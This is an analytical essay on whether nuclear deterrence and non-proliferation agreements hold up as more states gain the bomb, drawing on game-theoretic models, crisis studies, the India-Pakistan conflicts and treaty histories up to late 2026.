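Waltz had already argued that soldiers may be more cautious than civilians, because they hate uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like. He also cites a speech by Francis Matthews, Truman's navy secretary, that seemed to favour preventive war against the Soviet Union. Matthews was a civilian, so the example fits Sagan's theory badly. Sagan accepts that officers may be no keener than civilians to use force in general, and limits his claim to preventive war.

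Even if Waltz is right about the typical state, the risk that worries Sagan grows with the number of new nuclear states, since each has to get through the dangerous early years. If each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so safely, and their chances are independent, the chance that ten new nuclear states all succeed is about 60 per cent. Each of the 184 states that now lack the bomb would need about a 99.94 per cent chance of success for there to be a 90 per cent chance that all of them succeed.

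Sagan compares the Cold War to a walk across thin ice that the two superpowers managed once. He would like the United States and Russia to copy some of the newest nuclear states, which have very small arsenals, put civilians in charge of the warheads, and store weapon components apart from the missiles. Separate storage makes an accidental detonation unlikely, but a government that fears a surprise attack will want to assemble its weapons. His requirement that arsenals be safe from accidents can therefore conflict with his requirement that they be able to survive a first strike.

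### Counting states and pairs

Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, assume that a two-sided conflict may turn nuclear if only one side has nuclear weapons, but is unlikely to if both do, because each fears retaliation. On this assumption, the chance of such a conflict turning nuclear first rises as more states get the bomb, then falls, and reaches zero when every state has it.

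If k of 193 states have nuclear weapons, exactly one state is armed in k(193 − k) pairs of states, and both are armed in k(k − 1)/2 pairs.

| Armed states | Pairs with one armed state | Pairs with two |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,656 | 36 |
| 96 | 9,312 | 4,560 |
| 184 | 1,656 | 16,836 |
| 193 | 0 | 18,528 |

On these assumptions, a world with 184 nuclear states would be about as safe as today's. But during the transition, the number of pairs in which only one state has nuclear weapons would rise to more than five times today's.

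The result also depends heavily on treating the risk between two armed states as zero. If that risk is small but not zero, the total across 18,528 pairs may be large. Arming everyone would lower the total only if a pair with two armed states were at least eleven times as safe as a pair with one. That condition is hard to meet because pairs with one armed state have so far avoided nuclear use, even though nuclear states have fought many wars against states without the bomb. Waltz suggests that attackers hold back because they cannot know how other nuclear powers would react.

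Two economists, Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito, took up the same problem in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (1981). In *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, Brito and Intriligator (1996) point out that knowing whether each state becomes more or less likely to start a war is not enough to predict whether the total risk will rise or fall. Suppose nine states each have the same small chance of starting a nuclear war. If a tenth joins them, the total risk falls only if every state becomes more than 10 per cent less likely to start one. If they become only 5 per cent less likely, deterrence has worked on all of them but the total risk still rises. A model would have to predict the size of the change, and they think that most models in economics and political science cannot do this.

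They also suspect that most of the danger comes from accidents and other unintended acts, which fear of retaliation does much less to prevent. If no government ever started a nuclear war on purpose, but each armed state had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of starting one by mistake, the median time to a nuclear war would fall from the previous section's 770 years for nine armed states to about 36 years for 193.

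A chapter in a volume from Johns Hopkins APL, an American research laboratory, identifies twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously considered using them, or might have considered it, and thirteen in which a weapon nearly went off by accident or without authorization.

Experts seem to think that the risk a new nuclear state adds depends heavily on which state it is and who its enemies are. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, surveyed 110 experts, who gave a median 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. (Forty-one forecasters with strong track records said 1 per cent.) The median expert thought the risk would rise by half if Iran got the bomb. A tenth nuclear state that was as dangerous as the average of the other nine, and didn't change how they behaved, would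 raise it by only about 11 per cent. The experts answered before the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026.

### Arsenals sized for somebody else

Most of the 18,528 pairs of states would have nothing to fight about, but a state cannot build a separate arsenal for each of its enemies.

Suppose three states each want as many warheads as the other two combined. If they all have 100, each needs 200, and once they all have 200, each needs 400. No arsenals above zero satisfy all three. Two states can agree to have equal arsenals, but that no longer satisfies either of them once both also worry about a third.

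The problem doesn't arise if each state wants only enough surviving warheads to destroy a few cities, which Waltz thinks is all a sensible state needs. But whether a force will survive depends on how many warheads others could aim at it. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, a draft paper by Kroenig and Trager (2015), treats a state with more than 75 per cent of two states' combined warheads as having a possible first-strike advantage, because it could aim at least three at each of its opponent's. A state that builds 700 warheads to match an enemy's 700 also has this possible advantage over a neighbour with 200, even if it never thinks about the neighbour. If the neighbour builds more in response, it may frighten a fourth state.

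### Finding the attacker

Deterrence also requires the victim to know whom to punish. Let G be what an attacker would gain, H the harm it would suffer from retaliation, and q the chance that the victim identifies it and retaliates. The threat deters only if

qH > G.

When only two states have nuclear weapons, q, the chance that the victim punishes the right state, is close to 1. When nine have them, a victim with no evidence has eight suspects. If it picked one at random, q would be 1/8, and to deter an attack the punishment would have to be more than eight times as large as the attacker's gain. With 193 armed states, it would have to be more than 192 times as large.

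That may still be enough to deter an attack. Waltz imagines a government secretly destroying an Israeli city to block a peace settlement, and asks who would take the risk when nobody could be sure of staying unidentified. For such a government, losing its own capital could easily be 192 times as bad as accepting a peace settlement between others.

The calculation overstates deterrence in one way, though, because few governments would destroy a city picked at random. If the victim insists on being 90 per cent sure who attacked and the evidence never gets that far, q is zero and no punishment is large enough to deter. How sure the victim can be depends heavily on the method of attack. Radar can trace a missile from a silo back to the country that launched it. A bomb in a ship's hold leaves investigators with much less evidence, and so might a missile from a submarine if dozens of countries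 had submarines.

Punishing on weak evidence can itself weaken deterrence. Suppose a state expects somebody to attack another country anyway, and thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of being blamed even if it does nothing. If attacking would raise that chance to 30 per cent, only the extra 10 percentage points deter it. Waltz himself imagines a nuclear Libya being punished for another country's anonymous attack because the victim wanted an excuse to silence Libya. He concludes that such states would learn to be careful, even in what they say. But the chance that the wrong state will be punished also gives a third country a reason to attack in secret and let two of its enemies destroy each other.

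Real governments do act without public proof. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), little public information linked Pakistan to the group responsible, but most outside governments accepted India's conclusion because Pakistan had long supported militant groups. So q may be high for a state with a bad record and much lower for one that nobody suspects.

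### Three-way duels

In a duel, each player has only one possible target. With three players, each has to choose whom to shoot, and being the best shot can be a disadvantage.

Suppose Alice always hits, Bob hits two times in three and Carol hits one time in three. They take turns shooting, Carol first, then Bob, then Alice, until only one is alive. Carol should miss her first shot on purpose. If she killed Bob, Alice would certainly kill her, and if she killed Alice, Bob would get the next shot at her. Bob then shoots at Alice, since she would otherwise kill him. If he hits, Carol has the first shot in a duel with Bob, which she wins with probability 3/7. If he misses, Alice kills him, and Carol gets one shot at Alice before Alice kills her too. Carol survives about 40 per cent of the time, Bob 38 per cent and Alice 22 per cent.

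If nuclear states behaved like this, the strongest would have the most to fear, and weak states would benefit from waiting while the strong ones fought. A state pulling ahead might attack early, knowing that the others had reason to attack it.

In practice, nuclear states have been more tempted to attack the weakest state than the strongest. Waltz records that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered striking China in the early years of its nuclear program. Unlike a dead duellist, a country with a second-strike capability can shoot back, so the strongest state is usually the worst one to attack.

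A third player can also keep the peace. If Alice, Bob and Carol all have perfect aim but only one bullet each, whoever shoots first will be unarmed and facing someone with a loaded gun, so each has a reason to wait. Waltz similarly thought that deterrence of the Soviet Union was stronger because Moscow had to worry about British, French and Chinese forces as well as American ones, which complicated its calculations. This works only if the attacker believes the third state might strike it, and when alliances shift, the attacker may hope that state will be grateful instead.

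### What happens in crises

Past crises offer some support for the optimists. Asal and Beardsley (2007), in *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior*, compared the levels of violence in a database of international crises. Crises that involved a nuclear state were more likely to end without violence, and the likelihood of war kept falling as the number of nuclear states involved rose. This held when they controlled for other factors, including the states' non-nuclear strength. They add that their findings do not suggest that bringing more nuclear states into a crisis can prevent war, and cannot be used to assess the other risks of proliferation.

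In a later paper, *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that opponents of nuclear states hold back from violence, but that nuclear weapons have little effect on how often crises occur. More nuclear states could therefore make crises safer without reducing their number.

Studies of pairs of states disagree more sharply. One earlier estimate implied that two nuclear states are 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Bell and Miller (2015) reanalysed the question in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* and found no significant difference. In an article about this work, Bell and Miller (2013) explain that the earlier author made a computational error. They also note that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight one another, because most are far apart and a conventional war between great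 powers would be ruinous anyway. Another reanalysis, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, criticises Bell and Miller for pooling very different pairs of states and finds a robust deterrent effect.

### Safe enough to fight

Even if nuclear weapons prevent large wars, they may encourage small ones. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. When both sides can retaliate, neither expects the other to start a nuclear war, so a limited attack with ordinary weapons seems safer.

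In a model by the political scientist Robert Powell, a challenger decides how much conventional force to use against a nuclear-armed defender. More force gives it a better chance of winning if the fighting stays limited, but also makes a nuclear war more likely. A weak state that cares a lot about the issue can gain from this danger, because a stronger opponent is afraid to use its full strength. Powell thinks this describes Pakistan's position over Kashmir.

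Kroenig and Trager tested the paradox on disputes between nuclear states from 1950 to 1992. They counted a pair as stable if each side could reach the other's homeland with nuclear weapons, and found that disputes were 950 per cent more likely in stable pairs than in unstable ones. The data covered only 46 disputes, which included threats and shows of force as well as fighting.

Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, object that most studies compare nuclear rivals with pairs of states that are nothing like them, such as Tanzania and Turkey. They instead compared each of three nuclear rivalries with a weighted mix of other pairs whose history of conflict had been similar until both rivals had the bomb. After that point, India and Pakistan fought more than their comparison mix, but China and India did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States, though there were few years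 of data for that last pair.

Nuclear rivals may also fight through others. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict, which they say earlier studies overlooked.

Making nuclear escalation less likely can make conventional war more likely. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 paper, attributes the peace between nuclear states to the fear that any conventional war could escalate by accident. If governments make escalation less likely, they remove some of this fear. If better safeguards halved the chance that a small war turns nuclear, but the number of small wars tripled, the total risk of nuclear war would rise by half.

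### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the next year they fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir. The fighting killed over a thousand people, but India kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control, which divides the territory. Bailo and Goldsmith compare two explanations for this restraint. Kapur quotes India's army chief at the time, who said that the government wanted international support. Ganguly thinks that Indian leaders were mainly afraid of Pakistan's bomb. Bailo and Goldsmith don't think the available evidence shows which explanation is right. It is equally hard to tell whether the bomb made Pakistan bolder in the first place, though War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* argues that it didn't.

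In 2025 India waited fifteen days after the killings at Pahalgam, then struck nine sites in Pakistan that it described as terrorist infrastructure. It avoided military targets at first. Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft, and over the next three days the two countries attacked each other with drones and missiles, including some types that neither had used against the other before. Fewer than 200 people seem to have died. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* calls the conflict their most severe military confrontation since their 1971 war.

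Optimists can reasonably say that deterrence worked. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, count six militarised crises since the 1998 tests, none of which became a major war. Both countries keep their nuclear forces in a state that would require several preparatory steps before use, rather as Sagan recommends, and there is no public evidence that Pakistan began taking those steps in any of the five crises they examine. (Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, so he knows the subject well but is hardly neutral.)

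The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* describes India as raising the intensity in each crisis from 2016 to 2025, and the Stimson Center expects future crises to become more severe. Each side was sometimes surprised by the other's actions, and probably mistook some replies meant to be proportionate for escalation. Both governments then declared victory, which may make each more confident next time.

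They also had help from the United States, which played a major part in ending the crisis and seems to have been more effective than any other country that tried to mediate. In a world with many nuclear rivalries, several crises might need a mediator at once, and the obvious mediator might be a party to one of them.

### How little the record can tell

The Stimson Center counts only three cases of serious, deadly direct fighting between nuclear states: the Soviet-Chinese clashes of 1969, and the Kargil war and the four-day conflict of 2025, both between India and Pakistan. Because neither side used firearms, it leaves out a 2020 border clash in which more than twenty Indian and Chinese soldiers died. India and Pakistan are unusually hostile for a nuclear pair. On Bailo and Goldsmith's scale of conflict, which runs from 0 to 6, they averaged 3.54 in the years up to 2010 when both had nuclear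 weapons. The next most hostile nuclear pair, the United States and China, averaged 1.09, and 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs in the data had no conflict at all.

Forecasters have the same difficulty. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that they would need many cases of nuclear use and near misses to calibrate their estimates, but nuclear use has been even remotely plausible in only a handful of crises.

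Still, we can roughly estimate the risk of nuclear war in a world where every government has had nuclear weapons since 1950. Bailo and Goldsmith's data cover almost every pair of states from 1954 to 2010. Counting each pair once per year, about 0.5 per cent of cases involved a militarised dispute, which makes roughly 2,800 disputes. Suppose there would have been just as many in the nuclear-armed world. If one dispute in 10,000 turned nuclear, the expected number of nuclear wars would be about 0.3, and there would probably have been none. If one in 1,000 did, the expected number would be about three, and at one in 100 it would be 28.

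We can't tell from the actual record which of these rates is right. None of Kroenig and Trager's 46 disputes between nuclear states turned nuclear, but even if each had a one in 100 chance of doing so, there would have been a 63 per cent chance that none did. If every state had feared nuclear war, many of the 2,800 disputes might also never have happened. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out accidents and civil wars, and it counts a nuclear war that spread to twenty countries as only one.

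## Whether agreements to hold back survive more parties

A government that doubts deterrence would hold among dozens of nuclear states can try to keep the number from growing that large, usually through an agreement in which each state gives up the weapon because the others do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has 191 parties. The simplest model of cooperation gives no reason to expect an agreement to be fragile because it has many parties. Large agreements become fragile once states can make mistakes about one another and have secrets to protect.

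### When restraint pays

Two states decide each year whether to build a weapon. If both refrain, each gets a payoff R that year. If both build, each gets P, which is lower because they have spent money and are no safer. If only one builds, it gets T (for temptation) and the other gets S (for sucker). Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. In a single round, each state does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get P although both would have preferred R.

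Repetition can change this. Say each state refrains until the other builds, and then builds every year from then on. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. A state that always refrains gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets T once and P ever after, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Refraining is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

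Suppose a government gets a payoff of T = 4 from breaking the agreement while others keep it, R = 3 when everyone keeps it, and P = 1 after it collapses. Keeping the agreement is then worthwhile if δ, the weight a government gives the next period's payoff relative to the current one, is at least 1/3, so even rather short-sighted governments would refrain. If T rises to 8, δ must be at least 5/7.

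The argument breaks down if everyone knows when the agreement will end. In the final year, neither state has future cooperation to lose, so both build. Since both will build then anyway, neither has a reason to refrain the year before, and so on back to the start. *The role of decentralized punishment*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, points out that adding more rounds doesn't help as long as their number is fixed. The NPT originally had a 25-year term. According to *A subtle call to greatness*, American diplomats outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states in 1995 to make it permanent.

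Now let N states take part. Each one's restraint costs it c a year and gives every other state b. If everyone refrains, each gets R = (N − 1)b − c. A lone cheat saves the cost and gets T = (N − 1)b. If everyone builds, P is zero. The condition becomes

δ ≥ c/((N − 1)b).

In the model, adding parties makes restraint easier to sustain, because a state that cheats risks losing the restraint of more states.

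The model is too optimistic in two ways. Paraguay's restraint does very little for Norway, and if a state cares about only four neighbours, N − 1 in the formula should be 4, however many parties sign. The model also assumes that if one state builds the weapon, all the others will too. Few governments would believe that 192 states would do this, so a real agreement needs a way to punish only the state that cheated, and somebody has to bear the burden of punishing it.

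The political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, names three things that affect cooperation between states with no authority above them: the payoffs, the weight states give to the future, and the number of players. In his account, the number matters largely because with more players it is harder to tell who has cheated and harder to get anyone to punish them. A state that punishes a cheat by cutting off trade loses that trade, while all the others share the benefit of the punishment.

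### False alarms

Suppose each party has a 1 per cent chance per year of facing a false accusation that the others believe. If these errors are independent, the chance of a year without such an accusation is 0.99 to the power of N, where N is the number of parties. The table uses c = 2 and b = 3.

| Parties | Lowest δ at which restraint pays | Chance of a year without a false alarm | Average wait for the first |
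|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 98 per cent | 50 years |
| 9 | 0.083 | 91 per cent | 12 years |
| 193 | 0.0035 | 14 per cent | 14 months |

If a false alarm ends the agreement for good, the incentive to comply changes as if δ, the weight a government gives to next year, were multiplied by the chance of a year without a false alarm. With 193 states that chance is 14 per cent, and 14 per cent of δ is still far above the required 0.0035 for any government that cares about next year. All 193 states would therefore want to keep the agreement, but a false alarm would almost certainly end it within two years.

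The parties could agree to act only when two independent checks both pointed to cheating. The yearly chance of a false alarm would then fall to 1 in 10,000 per state, and 193 parties would again have a 98 per cent chance of a year without one. But they would also miss more real cheating. If each check detects a real weapons programme 80 per cent of the time, both detect it only 64 per cent of the time.

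Another option is to tolerate a few cheats. Boyd (2019) describes a rule that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied in 1988. Each member of a group cooperates at first, and later only if at least a certain number of the others did so last time. Free riders prosper if that number is low, but a few of them can end cooperation for everyone if it is high. Boyd and Richerson concluded that reciprocity could not explain cooperation in large groups. For example, if groups form at random and 90 per cent of people reciprocate, a reciprocator in a pair has a 90 per cent chance of a partner who also reciprocates. The chance that all the others reciprocate falls to 43 per cent in a group of nine, and to about one in 600 million in a group of 193.

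Takezawa's *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'* replies that the result depends on an all-or-nothing response and changes significantly if people adjust their contributions to the average of what others give. States have a further advantage over the players in these models because they can negotiate before they commit. Even then, it matters how many states must ratify a treaty before it takes effect. The NPT took effect after its three sponsors and 40 other states had ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are still missing.

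The damage from one cheat also varies between weapons. In what economists call a weakest-link public good, the smallest contribution determines what everybody gets, as with a flood wall that protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. A ban on pathogens that could kill billions would be close to a weakest-link good. The temptation to cheat is lower than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that cheats destroys its own safety too, but doubt about the others does more harm. Suppose each state gives up c by refraining and gains B only if everyone complies. If every other party independently has a 99 per cent chance of complying, a state in an agreement of two should refrain even when B is barely more than c, but in an agreement of 193, B has to be about seven times c.

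India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons without every other state following. Within a region, though, one new nuclear state may be enough to lead a rival to get them too. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, has said his country would get a bomb if Iran did.

### Inspection that reassures and exposes

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states often refuse the better inspection that might reduce both cheating and false alarms.

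In their model, one state could secretly arm and another wants to stop it. The first state's effort costs k in each period and has a chance λ of succeeding. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. A success is obvious to everyone. The chance that cheating comes to light in a given period is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ). Let V be the value that an agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war, and G what the arming state gains if it succeeds, compared with what it would get if the agreement collapsed. When the periods are short enough to ignore discounting between them, an agreement can work if

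[λ + τ(1 − λ)]V ≥ λG − k.

With V = 10, G = 50, k = 1 and λ = 0.1, the other state needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting a failed attempt. If better engineers raise the arming state's λ to 0.2, the required chance rises to seven in eight. So states that could build a weapon quickly need much closer watching. The need for detection is also why Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons, which satellites can't count, to be harder to limit than warships.

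If inspectors learned only whether a state was arming, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspection would leave the worried state no worse off than having no agreement, and both states would save the cost of an arms race. But inspectors who visit a base to look for forbidden missiles also learn how well defended it is. They may also recruit spies or notice that the army is in poor shape. The inspecting state may then do better by attacking than by keeping its word. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to expose cheating but not enough to invite an attack, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

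The trade-off depends a lot on what inspectors have to look at. Enrichment plants and reactors are usually few and large, and they make their product slowly. Turning that product into a bomb is a smaller job, which a state can do quickly at any of its many military bases and pass off as testing ordinary explosives. A treaty that limits the material is therefore easier for states to accept than one that limits only the final assembly. The trade-off also depends on how open a country is. Admitting inspectors reveals little about a country with a free press and civilian-owned reactors, but it may reveal a great deal about a dictatorship whose army runs the plants.

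Coe and Vaynman test this on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, but Britain resisted them because they would reveal its own weaknesses. The powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyard. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. The Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, would have needed inspectors inside the Soviet Union.

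Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors were supposed to confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his nuclear, biological and chemical programmes. He had suspended them by 1996, though he planned to restart them after sanctions ended, yet Iraq kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that he feared the United States would use what inspectors saw to overthrow him. The fear was reasonable, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspection teams to spy on Iraq. American analysts knew that Iraq had concealed programmes before, so they took the lack of evidence for new ones as a sign that it was hiding them well.

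That explanation fits Iraq's behaviour better than the theory that only cheats refuse inspection, but it is hard to use in advance because a state that was cheating would give the same excuse.

Iran is in a similar position now. The uranium that the IAEA can no longer verify includes 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which could be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. If inspectors found it, an attacker could also use their report to target it. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Tehran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme and insisted that the IAEA keep what it learned confidential. The AP got this from a confidential report that the IAEA had circulated to its members the same day.

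Adding parties can worsen the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting military secrets, since any government that receives an inspection report might be planning an attack. But with a shared inspectorate, 193 states don't have to monitor one another in 18,528 separate pairs. Small satellites and AI can make monitoring cheaper, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that they can also make an agreement harder to reach if they reveal military secrets along with violations.

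### The cartel behind the treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is officially a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to get them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology, and the five nuclear states the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament. Cynics see the treaty as a cartel that protects the monopoly of those five.

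In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the regime depends on both consent and coercion. Most states would rather live without nuclear weapons if their neighbours do too, so they comply willingly. A few want the bomb regardless, and the United States and the Soviet Union had to force them to comply. The superpowers could manage this only because there were so few. If 5 per cent of the 184 states without the bomb needed forcing, the superpowers would face nine difficult cases over several decades, compared with 92 if half did. The willing states also needed the coercion, because it reassured them that their neighbours would not get a bomb while they went without.

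The superpowers had to restrain their allies together, because if only one had done so, the other could have taken advantage. Coe and Vaynman trace this cooperation to the trouble that France caused the United States, and China the Soviet Union, around the time they got the bomb. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this. He thinks that Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and that Washington changed course once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, which made sharing nuclear weapons with allies too dangerous. If he is right, cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons was a by-product of mutual fear. But mutual fear can't be enough to sustain it, since Russia and the United States can still destroy each other and now cooperate much less.

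American pressure mattered in particular cases. Bell and colleagues (2023), in *The Washington Quarterly*, credit it with helping to turn West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan away from nuclear weapons. South Korea's dependence on American troops gave Washington unusual leverage, and in the mid-1970s Washington threatened to reconsider the whole alliance. The United States also offered protection, and an ally that trusts an American promise to defend it has less need for its own bomb. But some allies used this to bargain. In 1975 American intelligence noted that Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had at various times hinted at going nuclear to get more military help.

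The enforcers also made exceptions. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington wanted Pakistan's help, and US defense secretary Harold Brown said of Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". American officials eventually settled for persuading Israel, South Africa and Pakistan to keep quiet about their bombs, which gave their neighbours less reason to respond.

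Supplier controls also depended on a small group. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries, including both superpowers, then began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell. Their group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 members. According to *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, fewer countries can get what they need for a bomb when suppliers form a cartel, and suppliers find it harder to cooperate when several great powers compete. A buyer can then play one seller off against another. Private sellers can also undermine the cartel, as the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan did when he supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

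The NPT has 191 parties, but only about two governments had to coordinate to coerce others into complying, and about seven to restrict supply. False alarms and free riders are much less of a problem in groups that small. The treaty is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that mutual restraint works among many equals.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but has never had an inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it and cheated from the start. Biopreparat, an organisation posing as a medicine maker, employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove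 it, and the West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

This is about as serious as a treaty violation can be. In the simplest version of the repeated game it should have ended the agreement, but the United States did not rebuild its own germ arsenal. Nixon had given it up in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because the country had nuclear weapons and thought germ weapons were of little military use, so the violation did it little harm. A War on the Rocks article on past agreements argues that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and that states can reach agreements even in tense times. Both points fit this case. It would be a mistake to expect the same restraint over a pathogen that one state could use to win a war.

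Some of the Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. With inspectors, they might have learned otherwise. Governments negotiated over an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a secret programme and would expose defensive research and drug companies' trade secrets. They may well have been right on both counts. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also make anthrax, and a weapons laboratory can be small, so inspectors would need to visit many sites that hold valuable secrets.

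The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much stronger inspections than the Biological Weapons Convention. Its 193 parties declare their stocks and factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects them. Any party can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member country. To ease fears of spying, the host may cover equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of agent. Chemical stocks are bulkier than germ cultures, which makes them easier for inspectors to count.

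This system did worst in Syria, which joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. Ships carried away roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals the following year, a real achievement during a civil war. But the government had kept some chemicals back. It used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and investigators also blamed it for several chlorine attacks.

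A joint team from the UN and the OPCW found the Syrian government responsible for the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, and Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. OPCW members voted in 2018 to let the organisation name culprits itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for gassing civilians. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in, and the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been connected with the chemical weapons programme, compared with the fewer than 30 that Assad had declared.

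Parties to the ban on biological weapons couldn't recognise cheating, while parties to the chemical weapons treaty recognised Syria's cheating but couldn't agree to punish it. Oye's account predicts that cooperation will be difficult in either case. Enforcement of the chemical treaty failed even though only a handful of powers were involved in the decision, because a single protector with a veto can block punishment. No party has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection, perhaps because none wants to prompt a series of them.

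### Nuclear agreements in December 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of covid and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites an American assessment that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. If there was no larger breach, the two sides roughly kept to the limits for years without inspectors, which is better compliance than backward induction from the treaty's known end date would suggest. Both could still count missiles from space, and a small excess of warheads would not have let either side disarm the other.

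In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year without verification. President Trump called this a good idea, but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 before Washington had responded. The United States now wants a new agreement that includes China.

A third party had already helped to end another treaty. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces banned American and Russian land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. China, which had not signed it, built many such missiles. Miller notes that the United States and Russia accused each other of cheating, but both also had Chinese missiles in mind when they left in 2019. In the formula for two states, China's missiles lowered R for both, since each was holding back while a rival outside the treaty armed.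 Bringing China in would solve that, but China has the smallest arsenal of the three and has traditionally refused to negotiate until the other two make deep cuts.

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but that their statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals. Xi Jinping's separate statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first, which may be a sign of flexibility. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to speak of renewed arms control talks, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026). In *A New Start, or More False Promises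 on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association calls the result useful but badly insufficient. He notes that the three countries have had a formal nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, and that it has produced no concrete arms control.

The NPT is still in force, but its 2026 review conference failed after four weeks, mainly over one sentence. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the Americans insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. Conference president Do Hung Viet went through repeated drafts to find wording that everyone could accept, and said his goal was "to make everyone equally unhappy" (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without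 Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). The 2015 conference had failed over a proposed weapons-free zone in the Middle East, and the 2022 one over a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that Russia had occupied.

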